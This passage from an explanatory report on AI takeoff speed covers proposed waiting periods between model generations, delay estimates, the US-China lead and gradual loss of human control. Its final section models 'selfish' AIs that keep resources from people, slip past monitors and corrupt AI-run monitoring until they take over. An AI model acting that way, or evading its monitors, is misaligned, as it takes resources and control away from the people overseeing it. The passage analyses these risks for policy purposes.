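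| Deal with an AI | Unknown | Only if trustees and money are ready | Possible | Possible while people have leverage |
| Working teams of people and AI | Already in use | Yes, but AI may outgrow them | Yes | Yes |
| Brain implants for a million people | About seven years at the recent pace | No | No | Only in a long one |

The table assumes that people start responding on the first day. If officials need six months to recognize what is happening, a nine-month takeoff leaves them three months to respond, and even a nearly finished treaty might come too late.

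### Choosing a slower takeoff

The length of a takeoff is partly a choice, because companies decide how quickly to use each new model to build the next. In his September essay, Amodei wrote that slowing down made little sense in 2023, when AI was too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from it. He now thinks that even an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating limits among democratic countries, and seeking an agreement with authoritarian ones.

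The follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published at the end of November, suggests five principles for a law. One is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days after a company trains a significantly more capable model, during which the company could not use that model to improve future ones. A government agency could lengthen the wait. Anthropic has promised to try a 14-day version itself.

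The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks a 14-day wait is absurdly short. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that Claude would go through six more generations between the start of runaway self-improvement and the dangerous level. A 14-day wait for each generation would total 84 days, and a wait of 60 to 90 days for each would total 12 to 18 months.

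The real delay would probably be shorter, because researchers could go on working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, and Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, both estimated the delay with the AI Futures Project's model of takeoff:

| Wait after each model | Six full waits | Delay to a superhuman AI researcher | Delay to AI better than top experts at nearly everything | Delay to superintelligence |
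| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 14 days | 84 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | 360 to 540 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days for a 60-day wait |

A delay of 126 days is about a third of the one-year minimum Amodei hopes for. If the delay grew in proportion to the wait, gaining a year would require a wait of nearly six months. Other ways of slowing down gain even less time. For example, Lifland estimates that postponing one large training run by six weeks while research continued would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

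Waiting periods would do more to prevent the very fastest takeoffs. Suppose a takeoff consisted of six generations, each of which took a week to build and needed the one before it. Without waits, it would last six weeks. Five 60-day waits between the generations would stretch it to more than 11 months, and five 14-day waits to 16 weeks. The waits work only if the rule covers every important improvement. Otherwise, a company might go through the whole takeoff in steps each too small to count as a "significantly" better model. Lifland's estimates assume, generously, that the wait applies to every small improvement.

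In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) makes a more detailed proposal meant to close that gap. Companies would send an auditor a digital fingerprint of each version of a model and use that version only for safety testing until a waiting period ended. The wait would start at ten days and could rise to 90. The auditor could make an exception in an emergency, for example to let a company use a repaired model against one that was already causing harm.

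Many critics want a much longer delay. Lifland thinks it will take many years to learn how to make superintelligence safe. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate with China, resuming slowly only if the talks failed. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first and the world would have to wait for its benefits. He also believes companies can build advanced AI safely, and says Anthropic would stop if it concluded otherwise.

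The United States' lead over China limits what it can do alone. Chinese models have been about seven months behind on average, so a four-month delay would use up more than half of that lead if China kept its pace. China might slow down too, since its companies learn a lot from American models. But several years of delay would almost certainly require China's agreement, and treaties are among the slowest responses.

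### Losing control slowly

More time doesn't guarantee that people stay in control. In 2025, Kulveit and several co-authors argued that governments, economies and cultures have served human interests partly because they depended on human work and thought. As AI takes over that work, they depend on people less. A company might let AI choose its suppliers, then its products, then its managers, and each step could make sense on its own. Competitors that kept people in charge would fall behind, so people could lose control without any AI rebelling.

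Mohseni's model shows how slow this could be. In it, many AIs grow in proportion to the resources they keep. Most of them leave 10% of their resources to people each month, and a few leave nothing. Monitors catch 15% of the selfish ones each month and take half of what those have. The selfish AIs therefore lose 7.5% a month on average, less than the 10% the others give away, so they grow slightly faster. If they start with 1% of all AI resources, they have less than 1.5% after a year, about 5% after five years, and half after 14 years.

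If AIs also do the monitoring, selfish AIs can corrupt it as they spread. For example, if honest monitors would catch 30% of selfish AIs, the selfish AIs die out when they make up less than a third of the AIs and take over when they make up more.

In the 14-year example, monitors could have prevented the process by catching slightly more than 20% of the selfish AIs each month instead of 15%. They would have had years to make that improvement, but for most of that time they would have seen little reason in the figures to hurry.
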